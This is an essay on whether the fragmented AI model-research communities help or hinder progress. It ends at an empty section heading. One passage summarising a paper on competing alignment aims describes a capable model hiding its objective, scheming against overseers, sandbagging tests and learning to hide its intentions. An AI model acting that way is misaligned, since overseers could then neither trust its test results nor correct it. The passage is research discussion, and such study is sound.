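# Fragmentation in AI Model Research: Whether Separate Interpretability, Verification, Control and Refinement Communities Help or Hinder Progress

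## Four research communities and the dispute about their separation

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use large collections of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as an image or a question, into an output. An automated training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close enough to what the developers want. The developers can run and copy the trained model but mostly cannot explain it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

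Much AI research therefore begins after training. Some researchers try to explain how a model computes its answers, some test whether it works, some adjust its behaviour, and some study what further training does to it. These groups have developed largely separately, and researchers disagree about whether that is a problem. Part of the disagreement is about terms. *Specialisation* is the division of research by question and method, and hardly anyone objects to it. *Fragmentation* is a separation in which groups with overlapping problems seldom read, cite or review one another's work, or collaborate. A field can specialise without fragmenting, and researchers disagree about how far AI research has done so and what to do about it.

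*Trained models as scientific specimens* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, June 2026) divides AI model research into four communities, which it calls Explore, Verify, Steer and Refine. In plainer terms, these are interpretability, verification, control and refinement.

### What each community does

The interpretability community studies how a model produces its outputs. Its older tools include saliency maps, which score each part of an input, such as a pixel, by how strongly it influenced the output. A younger group within it practises mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Causal evidence counts most here. Barez and colleagues call a claim mechanistic only if it concerns the model's internals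 and rests on an intervention, such as deleting a component or patching in activity from a different input, to test whether the behaviour changes. Finding information inside a model shows much less, because the model may not use it. According to Biecek and colleagues, explainability researchers publish at venues for explainable AI, while mechanistic interpretability papers appear at conference workshops.

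Verification researchers ask whether a model works reliably where people will use it. They build benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks), do red teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail), and audit systems for faults such as bias. This is much broader than formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. Their evidence is the model's behaviour, and it gets stronger as the test data differ more from the training data. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, describe five levels of testing. At the lowest level, a developer tests the model on its training data. The middle levels use data from another period, region or device, and at the highest level an adversary with full access to the model looks for failures. According to Biecek and Samek, developers rarely reach the upper levels. Auditors present their work at FAccT, the Conference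 on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

Barez and colleagues repeat interpretability researchers' standing objection to behavioural evidence, that two models with identical outputs on a test may compute them quite differently. One may use features that remain reliable in other settings, while the other relies on brittle shortcuts.

The control community changes a trained model's behaviour without retraining it. ("Control" here means steering a trained model, not safeguarding against untrustworthy AI systems, as it does in AI safety.) In the simplest form of activation steering, a researcher averages the model's internal activity over texts that express a concept, then subtracts the average over texts that do not. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. Adding a multiple of it while the model runs pushes the output towards the concept, and a larger multiple pushes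 it more strongly.

Researchers judge a steering method by its intended effect, its side effects and how well it carries over to new inputs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods this way on two small open models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* For comparison, they included a baseline that just puts a steering instruction in front of the prompt. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than that baseline without also causing more side effects.

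Refinement researchers study how training or adapting a model changes its behaviour. They typically train an existing model further on chosen data (fine-tuning) and compare its behaviour before and after. Biecek and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models unexpectedly gave malicious advice on matters unrelated to code. A more familiar effect is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old knowledge as it adapts to a new domain. Biecek and colleagues name no venue for refinement or control, and several of the papers they cite on these topics appeared at large general conferences on machine learning, computer vision or language. This suggests that some of the "communities" are closer to research topics than to separate groups of researchers.

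### One X-ray model, four sets of questions

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams reported neural networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that the networks had learned something other than signs of the disease, and trained their own models the same way to find out.

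The 408 COVID-19 images in the training data came from a public collection of figures from scientific publications and other web sources. The images without COVID-19 came from a repository of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. A network could therefore score well just by telling the two sources apart, using any consistent difference between them, such as the style of the small marker that shows which side of the patient is which.

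A verification researcher would test whether such a model still works at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues did this with X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, and the models lost half their predictive performance. External testing can reveal such a fault without explaining its cause. It can also miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals. For example, networks can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray equally well at a new hospital. If the disease is more common among men at both hospitals, a model that has only learned to detect sex will keep part of its predictive performance. The team therefore warned that external testing alone may not be enough.

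Interpretability researchers would want to know which parts of the image drive the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues' saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. Such maps are only suggestive, so the researchers then edited X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 image and a disease-free image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 for the disease-free image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only a handful of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

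By itself, this work lacks scale and a way to fix the problems it finds. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only across many. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) write in *RoentMod* that current tools for chest X-ray models in general can identify shortcuts, but cannot measure how much they affect performance or remove them during training.

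Someone from the control community would take the marker as a known fault and try to cancel its influence in the finished model. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) describes a method for this, P-ClArC. Let $a(x)$ be the activity of one layer for image $x$, and $h$ the direction in that activity that corresponds to the artefact. The method replaces $a(x)$ with

$$a(x) + \gamma(x)\,h$$

where $\gamma(x)$ takes whatever value brings the activity along $h$ to its average over images without the artefact. No retraining is necessary. But somebody must have identified the artefact first, and the direction may carry more than the artefact. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) reports a strong relationship, in a dataset of artificial bird images, between the directions of artefacts and those of the classes themselves. Suppressing an artefact there pushed images across the decision boundary, so that the model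 changed its answer. The COVID-19 models would probably have been a bad case of this, since marker style and diagnosis went together in their training data.

The remaining option is to change the training, which is the refinement community's work. One popular family of methods trains a network to ignore which source an image came from, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that these methods cannot work when source and diagnosis coincide, as they did in the COVID-19 data. The developers would therefore have needed different images.

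Cooke and colleagues tried a similar approach for other chest conditions, using a generator that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves most of the anatomy unchanged. They first tested four existing models on the edited images and found that adding one disease shifted the predictions for others that had not been added. They then trained a new model on real and edited images together. In outside data, it separated sick from healthy better than a comparable model trained without the edited images for five of six diseases, by 1 to 11%. However, each edited image had only one added disease, and the new model developed the opposite fault, tending to underrate a second disease when one was already present. Cooke and colleagues found this only because they repeated their first test after training.

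The X-ray models are good evidence that the four questions depend on one another, but weaker evidence about the research communities. DeGrave and two colleagues in one laboratory did both the verification and the interpretability work in a single paper, without a prior merger of fields. The practical damage was probably also small, since DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent". The team did want more connection between methods, though. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek asked for "not just better methods, but a better ecosystem of methods".

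### The proposal for a Model Science

Biecek and colleagues want to build a discipline around that kind of connection. They call it Model Science and propose that it study the trained model as a scientific specimen. They write that model analysis is currently "fragmented across disconnected research subcommunities". Their requests include venues that span all four perspectives and a shared repository of findings.

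Biecek and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, under the heading that integration may be premature. The apparent fragmentation may be healthy specialisation, since each community has developed methods that suit its own questions, and forcing them together may dilute expertise without producing any synthesis. Biecek and colleagues concede that premature integration can be counterproductive, and they do not want to erase the distinctions between research programmes with different goals. They argue more modestly that the communities study the same object, face overlapping difficulties, and would benefit from shared vocabulary, standards and venues while each keeps its own methods and emphases, and they cite neuroscience as a precedent.

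They most expect a different objection, that all the pieces already exist. On this view, verification and interpretability have their own conferences, so there is no need to call the whole a discipline. They reply from experience that a researcher who interprets vision models often does not know who is doing the closest work on language models, and that an auditor rarely comes across the interpretability literature that might explain the failure under audit. Their testimony deserves some weight because they know the field well, but they offer no count of citations or collaborations to support it. The first example is also a gap within the interpretability community, which links between the four communities would not obviously close.

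The modest answer is somewhat at odds with the rest of the paper, where Biecek and colleagues argue for "a unified discipline" and conclude that "what is missing is integration". A reader could take this as a plan to merge the fields or just to hold a good joint conference. An argument against the merger would not necessarily apply to the conference.

The division of the field into four is not settled either. In August 2025 Biecek and Samek listed the pillars of Model Science as Verification, Explanation, Control and Interface, which covered interactive and visual tools that help people understand a model and judge how far to trust it. By June 2026 Refine had replaced Interface. Control included methods that train a model on human preferences in 2025, but the later definition excludes them because steering now means changing a model without retraining. Red teaming also moved from Explanation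 to Verify. Biecek and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the list and that their perspectives may not be the best ones.

The groups that they identify by place of publication do not match the perspectives either. These groups are explainability researchers, safety researchers, auditors and mechanistic interpretability researchers. Explainability and mechanistic interpretability both belong under Explore, and auditing belongs under Verify. Safety research does not fit under one perspective, since red teaming, removing hazardous knowledge and studying harmful fine-tuning fall under three different ones. The survey by Barez and colleagues also crosses these divisions, because its subject is mechanistic interpretability, yet it covers steering and how models change during training. It counts steering among the interventions that can support a causal claim, so the same operation can be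 control for one researcher and evidence about mechanism for another. The four names sort research questions well but only roughly show which researchers talk to each other.

### What the word "fragmentation" runs together

People who complain about fragmentation may mean any of three problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The mildest form of separation is a difference of methods. Testing a model at a second hospital and drawing a saliency map require different skills and answer different questions, and it would be odd to expect every researcher to be good at both. Biecek and colleagues want to keep this specialisation as much as their imagined critic does.

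Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe little contact between communities studying the fault that the X-ray models had. Researchers work on it under the names of distributionally robust optimisation, invariant risk minimisation, shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up its trainer's cues). All of them want models to rely on causes instead of coincidences, but according to Delzer and Bender they mostly cite work from their own community. The boundaries between these communities follow vocabulary and intellectual ancestry more than they follow the four perspectives.

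A lack of common standards can also persist among researchers who read each other's work closely. Yang and colleagues complain that existing steering benchmarks each cover only part of the problem. For instance, one checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction following, while another concentrates on safety. In interpretability, Barez and colleagues find that researchers use basic terms such as "concept" and "feature" inconsistently, and often validate a method by whether its results look plausible. Both problems arise within a single community. More contact with other communities might help if they have better testing habits, but it would not solve these problems by itself.

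There are three main positions on what to do. Some people want to keep the communities separate, arguing that each makes the best progress with its own methods and that researchers can combine those methods when a problem calls for it. Others want to merge them into a single discipline with common standards, arguing that their questions depend on one another and that separate groups waste effort and miss what the others know. A third group wants the communities to share vocabulary and venues but keep their distinct methods.

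## The case for leaving the communities separate

Nobody seems to have published an outright defence of keeping the interpretability, verification, control and refinement communities apart. The position is mostly stated by its critics. In *The Case for Model Science*, a version of the proposal described above, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) present it in three sentences as an objection to their own view and then answer it. Researchers who are happy with the separation presumably carry on with their work rather than argue for it.

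The closest thing to a real defence of separation is about the boundary between alignment research and mainstream machine learning, not the boundaries between these four communities. Ngo (2026), who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, wasted time explaining their ideas in terms that mainstream researchers would accept. Ngo now thinks they should have given the mainstream less attention.

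A fuller case for separation is that it helps each community make progress and that forcing the communities together would damage their expertise. Both claims can draw on older work about specialisation in science.

### Why separation might be productive

The four questions need different kinds of evidence, so research that meets one community's standards can fail another's. For example, Yang and colleagues found that activation steering did worse than plain prompting. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour. It matters much less to an interpretability researcher who adds a direction to a model's activity to test whether that direction carries a concept, because the test can succeed even if a prompt would have changed the output more. A single reviewing standard would probably misjudge one of these two uses of steering.

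The standards do overlap, since both researchers need to know whether the added direction damaged the model generally. A broken model's outputs are poor evidence about concepts too. A defender of separation can accept this and still say that the final verdict depends on the question. That seems right, but it is not yet a reason to stay apart, because researchers can read each other's work closely and still judge it by different standards.

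A better reason to leave the communities separate is that it takes years to become good at any of these methods, and a researcher needs peers who can tell good work from bad. *In Defense of Disciplines*, by the sociologist Jacobs (2013), defends university disciplines against calls to blur their boundaries. A talk Jacobs gave the same year, *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities*, explains how disciplines protect skill. Sociology departments, for example, mostly hire people with doctorates in sociology. This partly shelters sociologists from open competition, so they can spend years on specialised techniques and on speculative research with no immediate use. They still compete with one another for posts, students and reputation, which keeps them from becoming complacent. Disciplines also supply the people who evaluate and certify research, and Jacobs thinks this is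 hard to reproduce in interdisciplinary settings.

The skills may be less exclusive than this implies, since DeGrave's small team handled both verification and interpretability for the X-ray models. But the team mostly applied existing kinds of tool, and it takes more expertise to invent a new one or to judge somebody else's invention. Data on interdisciplinary careers would help show how much researchers lose by spreading themselves across fields.

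Peers also help only if their standards are good. More years among the same people could entrench a bad habit, such as trusting results because they look plausible. But Barez and colleagues, who criticize that habit in interpretability, know the field well, so specialists can evidently find some of their own faults.

A larger difficulty is that the four communities are not disciplines in Jacobs's sense. He reserves the word for fields with a closed loop of departments, undergraduate degrees, doctorates and hiring. Even demography falls short of this standard in the United States, although it has its own journals, associations and textbooks. Few universities there have demography departments, and most demographers look for posts in sociology. Interpretability and red teaming are much further from qualifying. Jacobs also expects any thriving field to adopt much of the structure of a discipline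 eventually, which advocates of Model Science could cite in their favour.

Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, goes further than Jacobs and suggests that progress depends on some failure of communication. Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher and historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, starts this later address from the idea that each scientific specialty has a lexicon, a set of terms that sorts the world into kinds. Two kinds in the same lexicon cannot overlap unless one contains the other, so no dog is also a cat. When scientists meet something that breaks the scheme, as the duck-billed platypus did, they have to redesign part of the lexicon rather than just add a word.

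After such a redesign, the specialists can make statements that the old lexicon cannot express. Outsiders can become bilingual by learning the new terms, but they still cannot translate everything. The shared lexicon therefore helps specialists work together but partly cuts them off from everyone else. Kuhn compares this to the formation of a species, when a population becomes reproductively isolated from its neighbours. He thinks it very likely that the sciences can collectively solve a wider range of puzzles this way than with one common lexicon, and that the energetic pursuit of unity "might well place the growth of knowledge at risk".

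Kuhn also warns that a field founded to connect other fields can become one more specialty. People often hailed physical chemistry and molecular biology as reunifying the sciences when they appeared, but each then acquired its own journals, societies and departments. Jacobs describes a similar pattern in nanotechnology. It had more than 75 journals by 2013, and some researchers who study publication patterns said it was dividing into at least four fields. Model Science could likewise become a fifth community.

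Kuhn's argument seems to give only limited support for keeping the four AI communities separate. He calls it a "brief and dogmatic sketch", and he came to it reluctantly. He offers historical examples but doesn't measure the benefits or harms of isolation. The four communities also fit his account badly. They study the same models and describe them in largely the same terms, such as weights, activations, prompts and test scores. Kuhn accepts that different lexicons agree in a great many places, and that communication fails only where they differ. The lexicons of interpretability and control researchers probably differ in few places, since both groups talk about directions in a model's activity. Interpretability researchers also use basic terms inconsistently, so they seem to lack the common lexicon that, in Kuhn's account, holds a specialty together.

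A defender could reply that this is why a young community needs time apart, to settle its terms before outsiders change them. Ngo thinks early alignment ideas were fragile and that exposing them to mainstream thinking too soon could harm them. This supports separation for a while, but Ngo hopes a new set of concepts will develop until it can replace the old one, so the separation would eventually end in open competition.

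There is also an argument from probability. Suppose that $n$ groups try independently to solve a problem, and that each has probability $p$ of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If four groups each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. If all four adopt the same approach and succeed or fail together, it stays at 20%. Some AI research seems to resemble this case. Barez and colleagues describe a split among interpretability researchers who work on safety. Some prioritise immediate interventions, such as steering and monitoring, without waiting for a complete understanding of the model. Others want a complete causal account, even if it takes substantial resources. Since nobody knows which approach will work, it makes sense to fund both.

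However, the formula applies to groups attempting the same thing, and the four communities mostly do different jobs. A lasting repair of the X-ray models would have required people to discover that the models failed elsewhere, find out why, and obtain better training images. If each job has an independent 20% chance of success, the overall chance is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, and giving the jobs to separate groups does not raise it. The argument is much stronger for rival approaches to a single question, but many of those are within one community, as the interpretability example suggests. Contact between communities could still reduce variety if it drew everyone towards the same fashionable method, a possibility that formal models of divided research effort address.

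Most of this supports distinct methods rather than isolation. Jacobs defends disciplines partly by showing that ideas cross their boundaries. In a sample of 45 recent papers from the *Journal of Behavioral Finance*, he found that 71% cited both economics and psychology, and 51% had co-authors from different fields. He also reports that ideas from psychology and sociology reach education research with little or no delay. If AI researchers rarely learn of relevant work in neighbouring communities, as Biecek and colleagues believe, those communities lack the openness that Jacobs relies on in his defence of disciplines.

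His argument against trying to connect everything is also weaker here, because four communities form only six pairs. Twenty fields with twenty specialties each would form 79,800 pairs, which is too many to connect.

### How forced integration could dilute expertise

The other argument is against integration that funders, conferences or journals impose by rule. A funder might accept only joint proposals, for instance, or a conference might send all work analysing trained models to a single pool of reviewers. Jacobs points out that if a funder reserved its interdisciplinary grants for people from different disciplines, it would exclude a future pair like Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, both psychologists, whose work helped to create behavioural economics.

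Merging the communities could harm peer review first. An auditing expert reviewing a paper on sparse autoencoders may be unable to tell whether its interventions were well chosen. The reviewer would then judge it by things anyone can check, such as the size of a benchmark improvement or the number of models tested. Researchers would notice what gets accepted and start adding such results to their papers, even when they have little to do with the research question.

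Some testimony suggests that this already happens. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, attribute gaps in the reviewing of alignment research partly to a "lack of appropriate reviewer pools". They want to publish careful work that a machine-learning conference is unlikely to accept, for example because it does not raise a score on a widely accepted benchmark. In later plans, the Alignment Journal describes the reviewer pool at these conferences as restricted, rushed and weakly motivated. The founders of a new journal have a reason to criticise the alternatives, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

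Specialist reviewers may all overlook the same missing comparison. The Alignment Journal plans to address this by choosing reviewers for each paper individually, partly from neighbouring disciplines, and paying them roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. If this works, journals can bring in outsiders without asking them to judge what they do not understand. It is too early to know, because in 2026 the journal was only beginning to invite selected papers.

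A merged field would also need common terms, and people may settle on whatever everyone can accept. Ngo's example is "goal misgeneralisation", a phrase that put into machine-learning language alignment researchers' worry that a trained model might end up with a different goal from the one its developers intended. But the phrase implies that there was a correct way to generalise from the training data, which the model missed. Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that "correct generalisation" has no clear definition. On this view, the phrase made the idea more acceptable by leaving out the difficult part.

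Ngo also gives a partial counterexample. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, used machine-learning terms for what he calls out-of-context reasoning, and this seems to have helped him and others do interesting experiments. Ngo concedes, too, that mainstream researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise. The evidence on translating between the communities is therefore mixed, and it rests mostly on one person's recollection. Among the replies to *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, one reader recalls that OpenAI's research on "weak-to-strong generalisation" deliberately put an alignment problem into terms that mainstream researchers could work on, and says that this did not succeed. Another worries that Ngo's way of talking will polarise people along group lines.

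In a merger, the larger or richer group may also get its way. Jacobs describes how this happens in universities, where academics have considerable say over hiring in their own department because they have the relevant expertise. When a programme spans several departments, the dean gains power, and when it spans several schools, the president or provost does. These administrators tend to plan over shorter periods, typically about five years for a dean, which is too short for much basic research. Jacobs cites a finding that Duke University did not renew most of its interdisciplinary initiatives after five years. Funders could have similar influence in AI. Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, made a significant mistake by pushing alignment researchers to engage with mainstream concepts.

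But staying separate does not protect small communities from large ones. Model builders are the largest and richest group in the field, and none of the four communities can avoid their influence. Biecek and colleagues complain that record benchmark scores are still the main signal of progress, so researchers lose interest in a model once a newer one overtakes it, even while many people still use it. The four communities might find this easier to change together than alone. A defender of separation could give the plausible but speculative answer that a merged group would have its own hierarchy, in which benchmark-based verification would rank highest because machine-learning researchers already know that kind of evidence best.

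### Conflicting aims under one name

The remaining worry is that a merger would hide real conflicts about what the research is for. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) make a detailed case that this has happened with the word "alignment". Their paper, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They treat alignment as a relation between two things and ask what has to match what. In the literature they distinguish three answers:

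- Task Reliability: an AI system's measurable behaviour matches what its developers intend. A model that describes an image wrongly fails to this extent, and so does one that cannot follow an instruction.
- Social Judiciousness: a system in real use meets some outside moral standard, so that its outputs do not create or worsen harmful social trends. A recommendation system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its designers wanted and still fail, because it makes its users addicted or polarised.
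- Takeover Avoidance: a future, highly capable system does not work towards outcomes that people would not want. The main fear is that such a system could hide its true objective until humans can no longer interfere.

Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict because some respond to dangers from incompetent systems and others to dangers from competent systems with the wrong aims. Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. People who care about social harms have good reason to reduce it, since models otherwise repeat misinformation, but someone who fears a takeover may object because reducing it makes the model more competent. A model with a more accurate picture of the world may also better understand its own situation, including when someone is testing it. If the model has bad aims, it could use this knowledge to scheme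 against its overseers or to "sandbag" (deliberately underperform on a test). Without specific countermeasures, progress on one kind of alignment could therefore set back another.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, released in 2025, hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5. Jha and colleagues use this to show that a model can improve at set tasks such as mathematics while getting worse at avoiding errors. In another of their examples, developers train a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable. The reasoning would then look better to users, but the bad behaviour might remain, and the model might learn to hide its intentions.

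The hallucination example shows how a conflict could arise, but Jha and colleagues do not measure one. They leave it to future experiments to find out how often work against hallucination increases abilities that are useful for scheming. They accept that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several ideals at once, but they want a positive argument before accepting that the ideals are broadly complementary. A book chapter, *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), attributes the perceived conflict between those two fields mostly to misunderstandings. However, that conflict is over attention and resources. Even if it is imaginary, a change to a model could still reduce one danger and increase another.

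Of the five recommendations Jha and colleagues make, the most relevant here is that major venues should divide alignment submissions into separate tracks and build a suitable reviewer pool for each. They also recommend that researchers keep policy goals apart from the scope of a technical project, admit their methodological disagreements, and use narrower terms for what they measure. Finally, researchers should explain the differences to policymakers, who might otherwise order an audit for demographic bias when they were worried about a system copying itself, or the reverse.

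To support separate reviewer pools, Jha and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) by Roytburg and Miller, who found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. Jha and colleagues infer that expertise probably clusters the same way. They consider Roytburg and Miller's suggestions for unifying the two literatures premature, because data on who works with whom cannot show whether the two groups' aims conflict.

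Something like this partly exists already. AAAI, a large AI conference, plans to have an AI alignment track beside the main one at its 2027 meeting. According to the 2026 call for papers on MyHuiban, reviewers were to judge papers in that year's alignment track by different criteria from main-track papers. But the track covers alignment as a whole, and Jha and colleagues want divisions within alignment.

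Their divisions concern aims, while the four communities differ mainly in their questions and methods. An interpretability researcher may worry about unreliable answers, unfair ones or an AI takeover. Within interpretability, Biecek and colleagues also distinguish explanations that justify a model's decisions to its users from those that help researchers question the model and find its faults. Tracks based on aims would therefore cut across the four communities, and a proof that two aims conflict would not show that two methods conflict.

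Some of the argument carries over. A joint venue should still match reviewers to papers and ask people to say exactly what they mean by a word such as "control". The example of trained reasoning also applies to methods, since a refinement researcher who makes a model's reasoning look better may remove a warning sign that a verification researcher was relying on. But this is a poor argument for isolation, because two groups that never read each other's work would be slow to notice the problem. Jha and colleagues propose separate tracks within the same large venues, not isolation.

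It is also hard to find anyone who proposes the forced integration that this argument opposes. Biecek and colleagues want joint venues, a conference submission category for analyses of existing models, and money from funders for shared catalogues. They ask reviewers to judge such analyses on their own terms, which is close to what Jha and colleagues want. Roytburg and Miller call for bridges between the technical guarantees of safety research and the moral commitments of ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who also study the relation between these fields, warn against a forced synthesis.

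The shared repository of findings is probably the closest thing to compulsion in the Model Science proposal. Biecek and colleagues think it would need a single agreed vocabulary for the parts and behaviours of models so that researchers could compare entries. Contributors would have to fit their findings into that vocabulary, and Ngo's complaint about translated ideas could apply. Voluntary arrangements can also become compulsory in practice. If hiring committees came to expect publications at a joint venue, researchers would have little choice about adopting its standards. That risk is a weak reason not to start such a venue, though it is a reason to watch how the venue develops.

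### What medicine's divisions support

Biecek and colleagues compare the study of AI models with medicine, where basic research explains how a disease works, diagnosis identifies what is wrong with a patient, and treatment tries to change it. None of these can replace the others. Understanding a disease does not automatically yield a treatment, and an accurate diagnosis does not guarantee that the treatment will work. Doctors also used aspirin for more than seven decades before anyone discovered its mechanism. (Medical education is the fourth part of the comparison, though it matches refinement badly: medical schools train the doctors, while refinement researchers train the patient.)

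Steering resembles early aspirin in that, according to Biecek and colleagues, current methods often work without anyone being able to explain why. This is good support for distinct methods, since control researchers need not wait for interpretability researchers to finish. Biecek and colleagues also conclude from their comparisons with medicine and agriculture that AI needs "distinct communities" for verification, explanation and control, which seems similar to the arrangement they want to improve.

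But aspirin is a much worse precedent for ignoring verification than for ignoring interpretability. Doctors can use a treatment before anyone can explain how it works, but they still have to find out whether patients get better and what side effects they suffer. Similarly, control researchers could manage for some time with little interpretability research, but they would still need testing.

Medicine also links its specialists. Biecek and colleagues describe research universities, diagnostic laboratories, clinics and medical schools as separate but interconnected. Medical school teaches surgeons enough to understand a pathologist's report, though they don't need to know how to prepare the tissue sample. An auditor who finds a fault in an AI model has no comparable routine for passing the case to someone who might explain it. Even in medicine, researchers describe a "valley of death" between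 one phase of research and the next, and according to Biecek and colleagues, expertise from the neighbouring phases is not enough to cross it. This suggests that better connections may require people who specialise in making them, which is different from merging the existing groups.

Medicine has kept its specialties even though some of the links between them are compulsory. Medical students have to study subjects they will never practise, and regulators generally require clinical trials before a company can sell a new drug, however convincing its explanation of how the drug works. Cardiologists still judge the work done in cardiology. Forced integration is probably most harmful when it makes people judge methods they do not understand, and much less harmful when it makes them learn the basics of a neighbouring field or submit their results to an outside test.

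The comparison with medicine perhaps favors integration too much, because doctors, pathologists and medical researchers mostly agree about what counts as a good outcome for a patient. If Jha and colleagues are right, AI researchers often disagree about what counts as a good outcome for a model, and an institution that connects their methods would not settle that disagreement.

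## The case that separation hinders progress

The view that separation hinders progress is much easier to find in print than the view that it helps. Many papers on AI models begin with the complaint that the field is fragmented, and some then propose a way to join it up. Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, describe alignment research as "deeply divided". Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, think that evaluation researchers have become insular and overlook one another's advances.

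Complaints like these tend to run together four harms:

- Researchers do work twice, because one group doesn't know that another has already solved its problem.
- Findings don't travel. One team learns something about a model, and other people who work on that model or a close relative never hear of it.
- Researchers can't compare results, because they use different terms, tests or assumptions.
- Some problems belong to nobody, since every community sees them as outside its own question.

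The most serious of these is probably that some problems are left without a community responsible for them. Duplicated work is probably the least serious, since a second group that reaches the same result independently at least confirms it.

### Duplicated work and findings that do not travel

The most detailed evidence of duplication concerns attribution, which means scoring how much different factors contributed to a model's output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) compares work in three fields. Researchers in explainable AI score parts of the input, such as pixels, while those in data-centric AI score training examples and those in mechanistic interpretability score internal components, such as neurons. According to the paper, the three groups developed similar methods in parallel and gave them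 different names.

The simplest method in each literature is to take something away and see what changes. A researcher can cover part of an image with a grey square, retrain the model without one example, or overwrite the activity of one component. This can miss interactions. If two pixels carry the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing. All three literatures have dealt with this by borrowing the Shapley value from game theory, which treats the pixels, examples or neurons as players in a team. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the players in $S$ take part. The score of player $i$ is

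$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average amount that $i$ adds across all the orders in which the players could join. Only the meaning of "player" differs between the literatures. They also share the main difficulty. The number of subsets doubles with each extra player, so researchers have to approximate the average. The problem is worst when the players are training examples, because every subset requires training another model.

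Zhang and colleagues sort the methods into a table and suggest filling its empty cells. For example, researchers have scored inputs and training data using second-order gradients, which measure how the effect of one small change depends on another. The table lists no such method for components. An empty cell is only weak evidence of a missed opportunity, since the method might not work there or might require too much computation.

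The filled cells are ambiguous too. Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to training data in 2019 and to neurons in 2020. In that case the similarity arose because the same researchers carried an idea across the boundary, not because separate groups duplicated work.

Zhang and colleagues also report the view that the three areas benefited from developing separately, because each has its own aims and methods are easier to compare within a field. For instance, people who score components can compare their results with pruning, which removes the less important parts of a network. Zhang and colleagues reply that a common framework can still help. Their best example is earlier work by Han and others on eight popular methods for scoring inputs, all of which fit a simple model to the complicated one near a given input. The methods differ only in what they count as near and how they measure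 the error, which helps explain why they can disagree about the same prediction. This is a gain from unification, though all eight methods belong to explainable AI.

Different vocabularies may make duplication more likely. Bereska and Gavves (2024) complained in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that mechanistic interpretability researchers wrote about "polysemanticity" and "superposition" where mainstream researchers wrote about distributed representations and how to disentangle them. All these terms concern how a network spreads concepts over many neurons, so that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves wanted researchers to use the established terms, partly so that outsiders could contribute without intending to.

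But the newer terms are more than synonyms. Superposition is the hypothesis that neurons respond to several things because the network represents many features with a limited number of neurons. Bereska and Gavves mention that redundancy could have the same effect. Requiring everyone to use the older terms could have blurred the distinction between the observation and this possible explanation.

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe described a divide between the mechanistic interpretability community and an older community that also studies language models. Barez and colleagues report that previously scattered groups have since increasingly converged under the name of mechanistic interpretability.

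The complaint that findings don't spread between researchers is more convincing. Biecek and colleagues write that findings about particular models are scattered across papers, blog posts and internal documents. Someone who discovers that a vision model relies on misleading textures has no established place to record it, so people who work on related models rarely find out. This could matter a lot for widely copied models such as Alibaba's Qwen family, which has more than 180,000 derivatives that may inherit the original models' faults.

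Some testimony from a neighbouring dispute also suggests that separation hinders progress. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which concerns research with human participants in AI safety and ethics, experts described the barrier as access to knowledge and people rather than disagreement about what matters. One said it was hard to connect experts in human-centred AI with people interested in it. The study also includes a warning that top-down unification could lead to academic gatekeeping, so it supports introducing people to each other more than merging their communities.

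### Results that are hard to compare and problems nobody owns

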